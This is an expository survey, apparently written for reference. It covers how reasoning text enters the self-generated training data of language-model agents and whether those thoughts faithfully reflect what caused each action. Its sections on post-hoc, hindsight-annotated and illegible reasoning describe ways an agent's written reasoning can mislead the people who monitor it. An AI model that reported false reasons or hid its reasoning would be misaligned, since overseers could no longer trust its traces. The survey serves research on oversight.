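# Reasoning text between actions in the self-generated training data of language-model agents

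## Thoughts, actions and learning from one's own attempts

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by issuing commands one at a time and reading the result of each. The commands may be clicks on a web page, searches, calls to other software or moves in a simulated house. Many agents also write a sentence or two before each command, noting what they have found, what remains to be done and why the next step makes sense. Developers often then train the model on records of its own successful attempts, with those sentences left in.

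One question about this practice is whether a model that learns from the sentences acts better than one that learns from the commands alone. Another is whether the sentences show what determined each command or only justify it. A developer who only wants a capable agent could settle for answering the first question, but anyone who plans to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning needs to answer both.

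### The ReAct format

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) established the usual layout for agents that alternate reasoning with acting, and the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the method as a representative starting point. At each step, the environment (such as a web page, search engine or simulated house) returns an observation. The agent then writes a *thought*, which is free text, and an *action*, which is a command that the environment executes. The agent's *history* is everything available to it before it writes the next thought: the task, the earlier steps and the latest observation. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt.

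An invented example, in which the task is to put a mug on the desk, shows the format:

| Observation | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|
| From the doorway: a cupboard, a chest of drawers, a desk. | I have to find a mug and then put it on the desk. People usually keep mugs in cupboards. | go to cupboard |
| The cupboard holds only plates. On the counter below it stands a mug. | No mug in the cupboard, but there is one on the counter. I will take that. | take mug from counter |
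| You are holding the mug. | I have the mug, so only the desk is left. | put mug on desk |

In the first thought, the agent splits the goal into two parts and recalls some everyday knowledge. At the cupboard, it finds something unexpected and changes its plan. In the last thought, it tracks its progress. Yao and colleagues list the same uses for thoughts and add another, which is picking out what matters in a long observation.

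An agent without thoughts chooses from a set A of actions. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought from L doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the history, so it can help the agent only by affecting what the model writes next. Yao and colleagues initially did no training and instead prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with one to six trajectories written by people, who typed their thoughts alongside their actions. For question answering, they put a thought before every action. In household games, where one task can take more than 50 steps, they used thoughts sparsely and let the model decide when to write one.

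### Training on trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that a given target text becomes more probable after a given context. For an agent, the context is the history and the target is whatever the agent wrote next. *ZeroHero* (2026) is a plain instance: a larger model plays through the tasks, and a small one, with at most 50 million parameters, learns to reproduce each response from the history that preceded it. Only successful attempts go into the data. When the responses contain thoughts, training raises

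log p(thought, action | history) = log p(thought | history) + log p(action | history, thought).

*Action-only training* removes the thoughts from the data and increases log p(action | history) instead. The longer formula conditions the action on both the history and the thought, but it doesn't specify how much the model should rely on each. When the history makes the action easy to predict, the model can score well on the last term while making little use of the thought.

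Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model attempts the task, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model's outputs from high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward is often a single number given at the end, in which case it applies to the whole attempt. If the mug reaches the desk, the remark about cupboards, which was wrong about this kitchen, gets the same credit as the thoughts that followed it.

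A self-training loop lies between these two methods. The model attempts many tasks, is fine-tuned on the good trajectories, and then makes the next round of attempts. The simplest way to choose trajectories is *outcome filtering*, which keeps those that ended in success without judging the thoughts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built the loop for single questions with no environment, starting from the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and about ten worked examples. In each round, the model wrote a rationale and an answer for every training question, and rationales that led to wrong answers were discarded. The original GPT-J, rather than the newest model, was then fine-tuned on the rest to avoid overfitting. The rounds continued until accuracy stopped rising. The full method, which also used rationales written with the right answer in view, reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense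 questions, 12.5 points above the same model fine-tuned to answer directly.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed why this resembles reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its right answer, and r and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model writes. To raise the expected number of right answers, one follows the average, over the model's attempts, of

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x).

The first factor equals one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so it removes failed attempts, just as the filter does. The second is the change in the weights that makes the attempt more probable. STaR only approximates the product of these factors, because it uses the model's most likely output instead of random samples and makes several updates on the same batch. A question that the model always fails contributes nothing, so the loop stalls once it has used up the questions the model can answer.

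STaR explicitly assumes that rationales that lead to right answers are better than rationales that lead to wrong ones. That is probably true on average, but a filter that checks only outcomes also keeps flawed rationales that happen to reach the right answer. Yao and colleagues read 50 successful trajectories of their prompted agent on a question-answering test and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them.

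The same researchers applied the loop to agents. They collected 3,000 trajectories with correct answers from PaLM-540B and fine-tuned models of 8 and 62 billion parameters on them. This worked better than the same procedure without thoughts. These were *teacher trajectories*, because one model wrote them and another learned from them. A *self-generated trajectory* comes from the model that then trains on it, or from an earlier version of that model. *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this with a search agent that improved over two rounds of training on earlier trajectories. The method used an AI model to rank individual steps and did not filter trajectories by whether their answers were correct. After the two rounds, a small fine-tuned model performed about as well as the large prompted model that started the process, with roughly a hundredth of its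 parameters.

Companies have since made this recipe one step in building large models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes sampling many attempts at chat, reasoning, coding and office work, and keeping those that score well on reward signals for each field. The developers then clean the data, fine-tune the model on trajectories that interleave thinking with action, and apply reinforcement learning.

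Much of the evidence about thoughts comes from agents that researchers only prompted or that learned from a teacher, so it may not carry over to self-training. A teacher's thoughts can contain knowledge that the student lacks, whereas a model's own thoughts are text it was already likely to generate.

### The test environments

The loop needs an easy way to tell success from failure, which is one reason the same few environments recur. The mug example imitates *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which turned household chores into a text game with six types of task, 3,553 training tasks, and 134 test tasks set in rooms the agent has never seen. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. When the agent buys a product, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 according to how well the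 product matches the requested type, attributes, options and price. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world with 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity.

HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, which a ReAct agent has to look up. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, including over several dependent steps. AndroidWorld sets tasks in the apps of an emulated Android phone.

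### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

Researchers who doubt that an agent's thoughts explain its actions often call those thoughts post-hoc, or "after the fact". The term has three possible meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a thought comes before an action can be a claim about the order in which they were written. A *hindsight thought* is written by a person or model after the action is known, then placed before the action in the training data. A *forward thought* is written before the action is chosen. The dataset's builders can tell which kind a thought is by checking the procedure that produced it.

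It can also mean that the thought came first but the action was already settled. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the word this way, for reasoning produced after a conclusion is already guaranteed, and they point out that writing the reasoning before the answer does not make it the cause of the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, apply the idea to agents by comparing two actions for the same history. The *prompt action* is the one the model gives when forced to answer without a thought, and the *CoT action* (for "chain of thought", the common name for written-out reasoning) is the one it gives after writing a thought. If the two agree, the history was probably enough to determine the action. This is especially likely with agents, since a long history full of instructions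 and feedback often leaves only one sensible next move.

Lastly, "post-hoc" can mean that the thought gives reasons other than the real ones. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) combines all these meanings in one definition: the steps are constructed retroactively, the answer is predetermined, and the text does not reflect the actual decision. The mug example shows why the parts are better kept separate.

Suppose the agent reasons at length in the doorway, decides to try the cupboard because people usually keep mugs there, and goes to it. A second program later replaces the rambling reasoning with the tidy sentence in the table. That sentence is a hindsight thought, but it gives the agent's real reason for going to the cupboard, and the agent made that choice only after reasoning.

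When the agent is holding the mug, it would put the mug on the desk even if it had to act without a thought, because the task names the desk. The thought comes before the action and contains the facts that produced it, but doesn't change what the agent does.

A stated reason can be false even when the thought containing it changes the action. Suppose the agent in the doorway would go to the drawers if it had to act at once. When it writes a thought first, a habit from training makes it name whichever piece of furniture comes first in the observation, here the cupboard, and it adds the remark about where people keep mugs. The thought changes the action from the drawers to the cupboard, but the stated reason plays no part in the change.

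Lanham and colleagues make the same point that reasoning can be post-hoc in their sense and still faithful, or unfaithful without being post-hoc. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that the two do not always occur together in practice. In its question-answering experiments, models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly where they began with a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning on its own was more likely where the initial belief was weak. An experimenter who treated unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning would therefore often examine the wrong questions.

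### Four properties of a thought

*Consistency* is agreement between the action stated in a thought and the action that follows. The thought about the counter is consistent because the agent then takes the mug from the counter. If the agent had opened a drawer instead, the thought would have been inconsistent. Consistency is the easiest of the four properties to measure because a reader can check it from the trajectory alone. It is also the least informative about causes, since a thought can be both consistent and idle, as the one before the desk is.

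*Causal dependence* is the degree to which changing the thought changes the action. Measuring it takes an experiment. For example, one might change the thought about the counter to a plan to search the drawers, and see what the agent does. The result can depend on the kind of edit. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four sets of two-choice questions. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. When they substituted misleading reasoning on one of those tasks, spotting anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model. The models followed reasoning they did not need. They were prompted models answering questions, not agents, but for agents too, showing that a model can do without the reasoning text does not show that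 it ignores the text.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a thought states the considerations that determined the action. The agent's shift from the drawers to the cupboard depended causally on the thought before it, but that thought was not faithful. The thought before the desk was faithful, although the action hardly depended on it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find a case where it differs from the process it describes.

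*Legibility* is how easily a person or another model can follow the thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 to 4 and explicitly separates it from faithfulness and consistency. Confused reasoning can still count as legible if a reader can follow it, but reasoning in a different language from the user's prompt scores 0. The false remark about cupboards would score 4 because it is easy to follow. An agent that wrote its thoughts in a private shorthand could be illegible even if it depended on every word and reported its reasons exactly.

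Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a related gap in models that looked for security flaws in code. In one model, they suppressed an internal signal tied to the written step "this is a vulnerability". The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence, at the edge of statistical significance, that the written step reflected something inside the model that affected its verdict. A jury of three language models then read the same model's reasoning, along with the code, the final answer and the reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with human experts 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

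## How thoughts enter the training data

The thoughts in an agent's training data differ in how much information was available when they were written. A model that writes a thought in the middle of a task has access only to the history so far. A model that annotates a finished recording may also be given the next action, the resulting change to the screen, and even the results of alternative actions. In both cases, fine-tuning makes the agent more likely to produce such thoughts from the history alone, before it acts.

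### Forward sampling and rationalization

The simplest source of thoughts is the agent's own successful attempts, in which every thought is a forward thought. Developers can make the outcome filter stricter. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that operates phones and computers from screenshots. Its developers first apply rules that remove obvious anomalies, such as actions that change nothing, and then have a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) score what remains. For some runs, human reviewers also find the step where the run went wrong and keep only the steps before it. *WebSTAR* (2025) also filters individual steps instead of whole runs.

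In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues tried to get training data for tasks the model never solved by sampling more attempts, with more randomness, until one succeeded. They found that this made the models worse, because many of the extra right answers followed wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

They instead used *rationalization*. For each question the model had failed, they marked the right answer in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale. If the rationale led to the marked answer, they deleted the mark and added the question, rationale and answer to the training data, as if the model had answered without help. Their example prompt asks where people put grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The rationale given is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout.

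Rationalization added 3.7 points to STaR's accuracy on the commonsense questions. After one round of training, it also raised accuracy on two-digit addition from below 1% to 32%. On school mathematics it made little difference (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it), but there it supplied only 0.5% of the training questions. These comparisons don't isolate the value of reasoning backward from an answer, because rationalization also adds training examples where the model is weak, which Zelikman and colleagues count among its benefits.

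### A3T: explaining actions chosen at random

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, brought backward-written reasons to agents. Their method, A3T (Autonomous Annotation of Agent Trajectories), uses chance to find actions that the agent would not have chosen, and a language model to supply the missing thoughts. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-3.5, prompted in the ReAct format, attempts the training tasks. A smaller open model, Mistral-7B, learns from the successful trajectories and becomes the agent.
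2. The agent attempts the tasks itself. Where it fails, the program composes new attempts, 40 per task in ALFWorld and at most 20 in WebShop.
3. At each step of a composed attempt, the program picks an action at random with probability 0.5. Otherwise the agent thinks and acts as usual.
4. For a random action, a second prompt, ActRe, shows GPT-3.5 the history and the action and asks for the reason. The program places this reason before the action, and the environment executes the action.
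5. Composed attempts that end in success join the training data, and the program discards the rest. It keeps the agent's own failed attempt as a negative example if another attempt at the same task succeeded.
6. Training makes the successful trajectories more probable and the failed ones less probable. The new agent then starts again at step 2.

The supplied reasons can be sensible. In the worked example in the ActRe prompt, an agent that needs a spray bottle goes to the first cabinet. The reason lists where spray bottles tend to be and proposes checking those places one by one, starting with that cabinet. In a composed attempt, however, the agent would have gone there because the action was chosen at random. The thought may be good advice for the next agent, but it falsely explains this action. Because GPT-3.5 writes these thoughts, the later rounds mix a teacher's text with thoughts that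 the fine-tuned agent wrote itself.

On the ALFWorld test tasks, the success rate rose from 86% after the initial round to 94% and then 96%, before falling to 95% in the last round. On 500 WebShop tasks, it rose from 45.4% to 49.0%, close to the human average of 50%.

LM-BUTLER, an agent without any thoughts, had already reached 96% on the same ALFWorld tasks. Micheli and Fleuret built it in 2021 by training a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters on expert demonstrations that contained only observations and actions. It used all 3,553 training tasks, whereas A3T used 600. A3T's thoughts may have made up for the smaller number of tasks, but so may its larger and newer base model, or its use of failed attempts.

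The main ablations in Yang and colleagues cannot settle this, because they vary the reward and the loss but never remove the thoughts. They do show that the loss mattered. After supervised fine-tuning on the second round's successful trajectories, including their hindsight thoughts, WebShop success was 45.6%, one more task out of 500 than before. With a negative weight on failed attempts, it was 49.0%. The difference was smaller on the validation tasks, where success rose from 41.0% to 42.5% with supervised training and to 43.0% with the negative weight. On this evidence, imitating successful runs with hindsight thoughts did little by itself to improve the WebShop agent.

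### Thoughts for recorded actions

UI-TARS drew on many recordings of people using software, which contained screenshots and actions but no thoughts. It first added thoughts with ActRe, which gives a vision-language model the history and the next recorded action and prompts it to write the thought in between.

*UI-TARS* also raises an objection to this procedure. An annotator that knows the action can write a thought that superficially matches it but lacks the reasoning that would have led to it. The developers therefore added a second stage, in which an early version of the UI-TARS model read the history without the recorded action and wrote several pairs of thought and action. They kept a pair whose action matched the recording, and they argue that the reasoning in these pairs is causally aligned with the action. The model could not have fitted these thoughts to a known action, but a match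 does not establish that the thought led to the action, because the model might have chosen the same action after a different thought or after none.

### Thoughts as a latent variable

A statistical account helps to show what the two stages have in common and where they differ. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, developed it for questions and answers, and it carries over to a history h and an action a. The thought z is a *latent variable*: it can influence the action, but a recording of actions does not contain it. The probability of the action is an average over all the thoughts that the model might write:

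p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(a | z, h).

Given the action, Bayes' rule yields the *posterior*, which is the probability that the model had written z if it went on to take action a:

p(z | h, a) = p(z | h) · p(a | z, h) / p(a | h).

The posterior favors thoughts that the model readily writes and that make the recorded action likely. It matters for training because the direction in which to change the weights, so that the action becomes more probable, is

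∇ log p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h, a) · ∇ log [p(z | h) · p(a | z, h)].

Ordinary fine-tuning on thoughts and actions increases the bracketed expression. So if the aim is to make a recorded action more probable, the best thoughts to put before it are draws from the posterior p(z | h, a). The second UI-TARS stage produces such draws by sampling thought-action pairs and keeping those with the recorded action, which selects each thought in proportion to p(z | h) · p(a | z, h).

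An annotator that knows the action draws from some other distribution, q(z | h, a). Because the logarithm is concave, any such q gives a lower limit on the quantity of interest, the *variational bound*:

log p(a | h) ≥ Σ_z q(z | h, a) · [log p(z | h) + log p(a | z, h) − log q(z | h, a)].

The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which measures how far the annotator's thoughts are from those the model would have had before the same action. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The last term does not depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning on an annotator's thoughts amounts to raising this bound.

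Suppose an agent is looking for a mug in a kitchen where dirty plates cover the counter. The mug is in the dishwasher, and R is the action of opening it. The agent writes one of two thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of the thought | Probability of R after it |
|---|---|---|
| z1: People usually keep mugs in cupboards. | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| z2: With so many dirty plates about, the mug may be in the dishwasher. | 0.2 | 0.9 |

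Then p(R) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the posterior probability of z2 is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. In the remaining 31% of cases, the agent writes about cupboards but opens the dishwasher anyway. An annotator who always writes z2 omits these cases, which lowers the bound to log 0.18 ≈ −1.71, below the true value of log 0.26 ≈ −1.35.

Data can be good even when the bound is loose. If fine-tuning makes the agent write z2 every time, and the agent acts on it as before, p(R) rises from 0.26 to 0.9. Hindsight annotation can therefore be useful, because an annotator can teach a rare but useful action by choosing a rare but useful thought. This works only if the thought affects the action. Here, the agent opens the dishwasher with probability 0.9 after z2 and 0.1 after the other thought. If the two probabilities were equal, making the agent write z2 would change its explanations but not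 its behavior.

The posterior describes which thoughts would have accompanied the recorded action if this model had produced it, so z2 need not be true or be the reason for the action. When the action came from a person or a random draw, its actual cause may not be among those thoughts.

TRICE, an algorithm by Phan and colleagues, uses hindsight only as a starting point. It generates a first rationale for each question with a prompt that may reveal the answer, then replaces that rationale whenever the current model reaches the right answer unaided, so the hindsight text gradually leaves the data. TRICE outperformed both STaR and fine-tuning on rationales written by people. Its derivation assumes that the rationale determines the answer, for example by stating it at the end. But an agent's thoughts are often compatible with many actions, as with a plan to "look around the kitchen".

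### Why success does not vouch for a thought

Outcome filtering can remove bad thoughts only to the extent that they lead to failure. When the right action is equally likely after every thought, p(a | z, h) cancels out of the formula for the posterior, and the posterior equals the prior. Bad thoughts are then as common in the filtered data as in the model's unfiltered output.

With invented numbers, suppose that 30% of a model's thoughts are bad:

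| Situation | Right action after a bad thought | Right action after a good thought | Bad thoughts left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five choices, blind guess after a bad thought | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Two choices, blind guess after a bad thought | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| One obvious next step | 95% | 95% | 30% |

Zelikman and colleagues ran into the problem in the first two rows. Their commonsense questions had five options, so a guess was right about a fifth of the time whatever the rationale, and they expected yes-or-no questions to let through many more poor rationales. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings. Agents are often in the situation in the third row, as the agent in the first mug example is once it holds the mug.

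Filtering whole trajectories is weaker still, as one of A3T's composed WebShop runs shows. The agent opens the first product on the page, then the ninth, then the first again, going back to the results each time. It then moves to the next page and buys the fourth product, which matches the instruction perfectly. Yang and colleagues present the run as sophisticated behavior, and it does show the agent looking beyond the first result, which it had bought when acting on its own. But because the final purchase was right, the second visit to the first product also enters the training data, preceded by a stated reason for it.

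UI-TARS checks each action against a recording, which solves the problem with long runs but not the problem with obvious steps.

### Annotators that have seen the result

ActRe's annotator is given the action but not its result, while other pipelines provide more information. In *OpenCUA* (2025), which extends ActRe to agents that operate desktop computers, a model called the reflector compares the screens before and after each recorded action and judges whether the step was correct or redundant. *CUARewardBench* (2025) reproduces the prompt for the reflector, which receives the thought, the action and both screens. A second model in OpenCUA, the generator, writes the thoughts from the goal, earlier reflections, the action history, screenshots and the action's code.

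Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, started from 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos and had to recover the actions as well as the thoughts. One model finds when the person in the video clicks, types or scrolls, and another identifies where they clicked or what they typed. GPT-5 then writes a thought for each of the 1.52 million resulting steps. Its input includes the action, the screen immediately before and after it, and transcripts of the narration, including the minute after the action. The prompt specifies four to eight sentences in the first person, with a summary of what likely changes on the screen, and instructs the model to avoid hedging and not to mention the transcripts or frames.

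GPT-5, the teacher model, writes these thoughts to explain the actions of a person in a video. When Lu and colleagues had people check 500 actions recovered from unseen videos, 65.8% were correct. When a click is recovered incorrectly, GPT-5 gives a reason for an action that nobody took.

Training on the video data before the usual fine-tuning raised success on a benchmark of desktop tasks from 9.3% to 14.1%, and to 15.8% when the agent had 50 steps instead of 20. The experiments vary the amount of video data but don't compare the same videos with and without thoughts, so the gain could come from the actions alone.

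### Early Experience: trying the alternatives first

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model to be trained proposes some actions of its own at each step of an expert demonstration. The environment executes the expert's action and the alternatives, and returns the result of each. The same model then reads all these results and writes an "internal monologue" about why the expert's action is the best. In training, the model has to produce the monologue and the expert's action from the history, without seeing those results.

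So the actions are an expert's, but the thoughts are the model's own. For Llama-3.1-8B, this *self-reflection* did much better than imitation of the expert, while rationales in the style of STaR, written without trying any alternatives, did worse:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with STaR-style rationales | 25.0% | 74.2% |
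| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predicting results, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm from STaR-style rationales to a lack of grounding. A model that explains an action without having seen its effects may invent facts, and fine-tuning then teaches the model those inventions. This is plausible, but the two datasets differed in more than the kind of thought they contained. The self-reflection data also included the original expert steps, while the description of the STaR-style data mentions only steps with rationales.

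The model in the last row of the table was trained without any new thoughts, yet it did as well as the model trained on reflections. It first learned to predict the result of each action, including the alternatives, and then imitated the expert. Across 24 pairings of eight environments with three models, self-reflection scored higher than prediction in 13, lower in nine and the same in two. Its clearest advantage was in planning trips under constraints, where a model with seven billion parameters scored 31.7% with self-reflection, 22.2% with prediction and 16.7% with imitation alone. In the other environments, much of the benefit may come from learning what actions lead to, whether or not the model learns it from written thoughts.

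The gains from reflection also don't appear with every model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-tested self-reflection as a baseline in *Agentic Critical Training*, which replaces imitated reflections with reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, self-reflection improved slightly on imitation, from 85.7% to 86.4% on ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and from 28.0% to 30.9% on WebShop. With Olmo-3-7B, it lowered ALFWorld success from 62.6% to 42.6%.

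### Thoughts that contain what the agent cannot know

The pipelines can be ordered by what the writer of a thought sees in addition to the history:

| Pipeline | Writer of the thought | What the writer sees besides the history |
|---|---|---|
| *UI-TARS*, second stage | An early version of the same agent | Nothing |
| STaR's rationalization | The model in training | The right answer |
| A3T, random steps | GPT-3.5 | The action |
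| Early Experience | The model in training | The action, its result, and the results of the alternatives |
| VideoAgentTrek | GPT-5 | The action, the next screen and later narration |

A writer who knows only the action can still produce a thought that the agent could have written, since every fact in it may come from the history, but a writer who has seen the result can put it into the thought. This happens in an ALFWorld example from Zhang and colleagues, where the task is to put two books on a bed and the agent has just arrived at a desk with three books on it. The reflection recommends taking a book and dismisses the alternatives: "Examining the desk or drawers does not surface new items or constraints." The agent has examined neither. Both actions were tried on a side branch, where the environment returned "Nothing happens", and the training example leaves that branch out. The prompt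 told the model writing the reflection to stay strictly within the information provided, and it did, but that information included results the agent would not have.

What the agent learns from such a sentence depends on whether it can predict the leaked fact from the history. If examining furniture at this point never reveals anything, the agent can learn this as a rule about ALFWorld, and its confident remark will usually be right. This may partly explain why reflections written with future results in view helped in these experiments, while STaR-style rationales written without them hurt. If the agent can't predict the fact from the history, it can only learn how often people or models asserted it.

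Suppose 100 kitchens look the same from the doorway as the one with the dirty plates. The mug is in the dishwasher in 60 of them, and a step limit lets the agent open only one thing. The agent always opens the dishwasher, so it succeeds in 60 kitchens, and outcome filtering keeps those 60 runs. An annotator who has seen the next screen then writes the thought "The mug is in the dishwasher" for each run. The thought is true in all 60, but a model trained on these runs sees the same history followed by the same unqualified statement every time. It learns to make that statement in every kitchen of this kind, and will be wrong in 40 out of 100.

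The general form is short. Let o′ be the observation that follows the action. The annotator draws thoughts from q(z | h, a, o′), while the model in training sees only h. The closest it can come to the annotator is the average

p(z | h) = Σ_{a, o′} p_data(a, o′ | h) · q(z | h, a, o′),

where p_data is the frequency of each action and result in the filtered data. The filter removed the 40 kitchens in which the statement would have been false, so the average assigns it a probability of one. Forward thoughts don't escape this entirely. If an agent sometimes writes that the mug "is" in the dishwasher and sometimes that it "may be" there, the filter treats both as equally good whenever the mug turns up. But the agent at least had to produce the overconfident sentence itself, whereas an annotator with the next screen in view has no cause to write anything else.

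Acting on a 60% chance is reasonable, and opening the dishwasher may well be the best action in all 100 kitchens. But a thought that reports a guess as an observation leaves a false statement in the agent's history, where later thoughts can build on it. A person who reads the trace cannot distinguish what the agent has seen from what it has learned to say, especially if the annotator had instructions not to hedge. Zhang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both evaluate their agents by task success, which is affected only if the false statement leads to a wrong action.

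Developers can use hindsight without putting it into thoughts at steps where the agent could not yet have had it. For some of the UI-TARS data, human annotators take a mistake the agent made and write the thought and action that should have come instead, then write a further step for the situation after the mistake. If the agent meant to bookmark a page but closed it, that further step has to acknowledge the error and reopen the page. The mistake is part of the history by then, so the agent can mention it. OpenCUA's comparison of screens can also provide usable hindsight if the description of a change goes into the thought for the following step. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) goes further and uses explanations of a finished attempt as a separate training target, alongside the actions taken during it.

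## Supervised fine-tuning with and without thoughts

Developers usually train an agent on thoughts and actions together and then report how well the finished agent performs. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) fine-tunes its research agent to maximize the likelihood of an expert's thoughts and tool calls at every step. *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a screen-operating agent an "inner monologue", but it also made the agent work from images alone and taught it to locate things on the screen before teaching it to plan. The agent's final score reflects all of these changes, so measuring what the thoughts contribute requires training a second agent without them.

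### The ideal comparison

Take a set of successful trajectories and make two copies. In one copy, delete every thought, including the earlier thoughts that remain in the history of each later step. Fine-tune the same base model on each copy, with settings tuned separately for each, and repeat the training a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. Then test each model in the format it learned. If S is the success rate, the quantity of interest is

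gain = S(trained and tested with thoughts) − S(trained and tested without thoughts).

The test format matters because fine-tuning on actions alone teaches a model to skip thoughts. If the test requires them, the model will probably do worse than it could, and the gain from training with thoughts will look too large.

The answer also depends on who wrote the thoughts. In most experiments close to this design, a stronger model or a hand-coded program wrote them, so the experiments measure the effect of training on a teacher's thoughts. Early Experience came closer to self-training, because the model being trained wrote its own explanations of an expert's actions. Llama-3.1-8B did better than with plain imitation when it learned from reflections written after trying alternative actions, but worse when it learned from rationales written without trying any.

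### ReAct on HotpotQA

Yao and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons by fine-tuning the two smaller PaLM models in four formats: ReAct; Act, which keeps the Wikipedia searches but drops the thoughts; chain of thought, which has reasoning but no searches; and direct answers.

When Yao and colleagues only prompted the small models, ReAct performed worst of the four methods, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories, ReAct performed best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every way of prompting the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every way of prompting the 540-billion-parameter model.

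Fine-tuning on searches, with or without thoughts, worked much better than fine-tuning on reasoning or answers alone. Yao and colleagues explain that searching is a skill the model can use on new questions, whereas training on answers makes it memorize facts, some of them invented. Thoughts also helped, but much of the advantage over direct answers came from learning to look things up.

Each model was appropriately tested in its own format, but the training data were probably not the same trajectories with and without thoughts. The description suggests that PaLM-540B generated a separate set in each format. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with ReAct prompts and 25.7% with Act prompts, so the two sets would cover somewhat different questions and contain different searches. If thoughts led PaLM-540B to search better, the ReAct data would be better training material even with every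 thought deleted.

Yao and colleagues ran a matched comparison for prompting in ALFWorld, removing the thoughts from the example trajectories and changing nothing else. The agent succeeded more often with thoughts in all six pairs of prompts, with relative gains of 33% to 90%. Without thoughts, it often failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of where things were. However, they prompted a very large model with a few examples, so the result is weak evidence about what a smaller model learns from training on thousands.

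### Thought Cloning: thoughts that are true by construction

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) used tighter controls and a much simpler agent. Their test environment, BabyAI, is a grid of nine rooms containing colored balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch in front of it and must carry out missions such as fetching one object and putting it next to another. A hand-coded solver supplied one million demonstrations, and fixed rules translated its internal state into short sentences such as "open red door to explore".

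Apart from some random noise that Hu and Clune added, these thoughts are faithful by construction, because the solver computed each move from the subgoal named in the thought. Language models' thoughts are not guaranteed to be faithful in this way.

The agent has two modules. One writes a thought, and the other reads it and chooses an action. At each step, training minimizes

−α · log p(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(action | mission, observations, thought),

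with α set to 2, so an error in the thought counts double. During training the second module at first reads the solver's thoughts, then gradually switches to the agent's own.

Hu and Clune compared this agent with two others that learned only from actions. One was a smaller network without a thought module. The other had almost the same architecture as the full agent and the same number of parameters, but its first module passed raw numbers to the second module instead of words. It could do roughly as much computation before each action as the agent that wrote thoughts, but its training did not specify what that computation should be.

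Each agent was trained five times. By the end, every run with thoughts beat every run without them. The difference from either control had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest a two-sided rank test can give with five runs on each side. The advantage also grew as the test missions became less like the training missions.

The most likely explanation for that result is that the sentences identify the subgoal behind each move, which the moves reveal only indirectly. Neither the size of the network nor the extra step of computation can explain it. Small networks trained from scratch can learn a lot from such labels. A pretrained language model may already infer that someone walking toward a red door means to open it, in which case it would learn less from the same sentence.

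### TimeWarp: eight combinations of text

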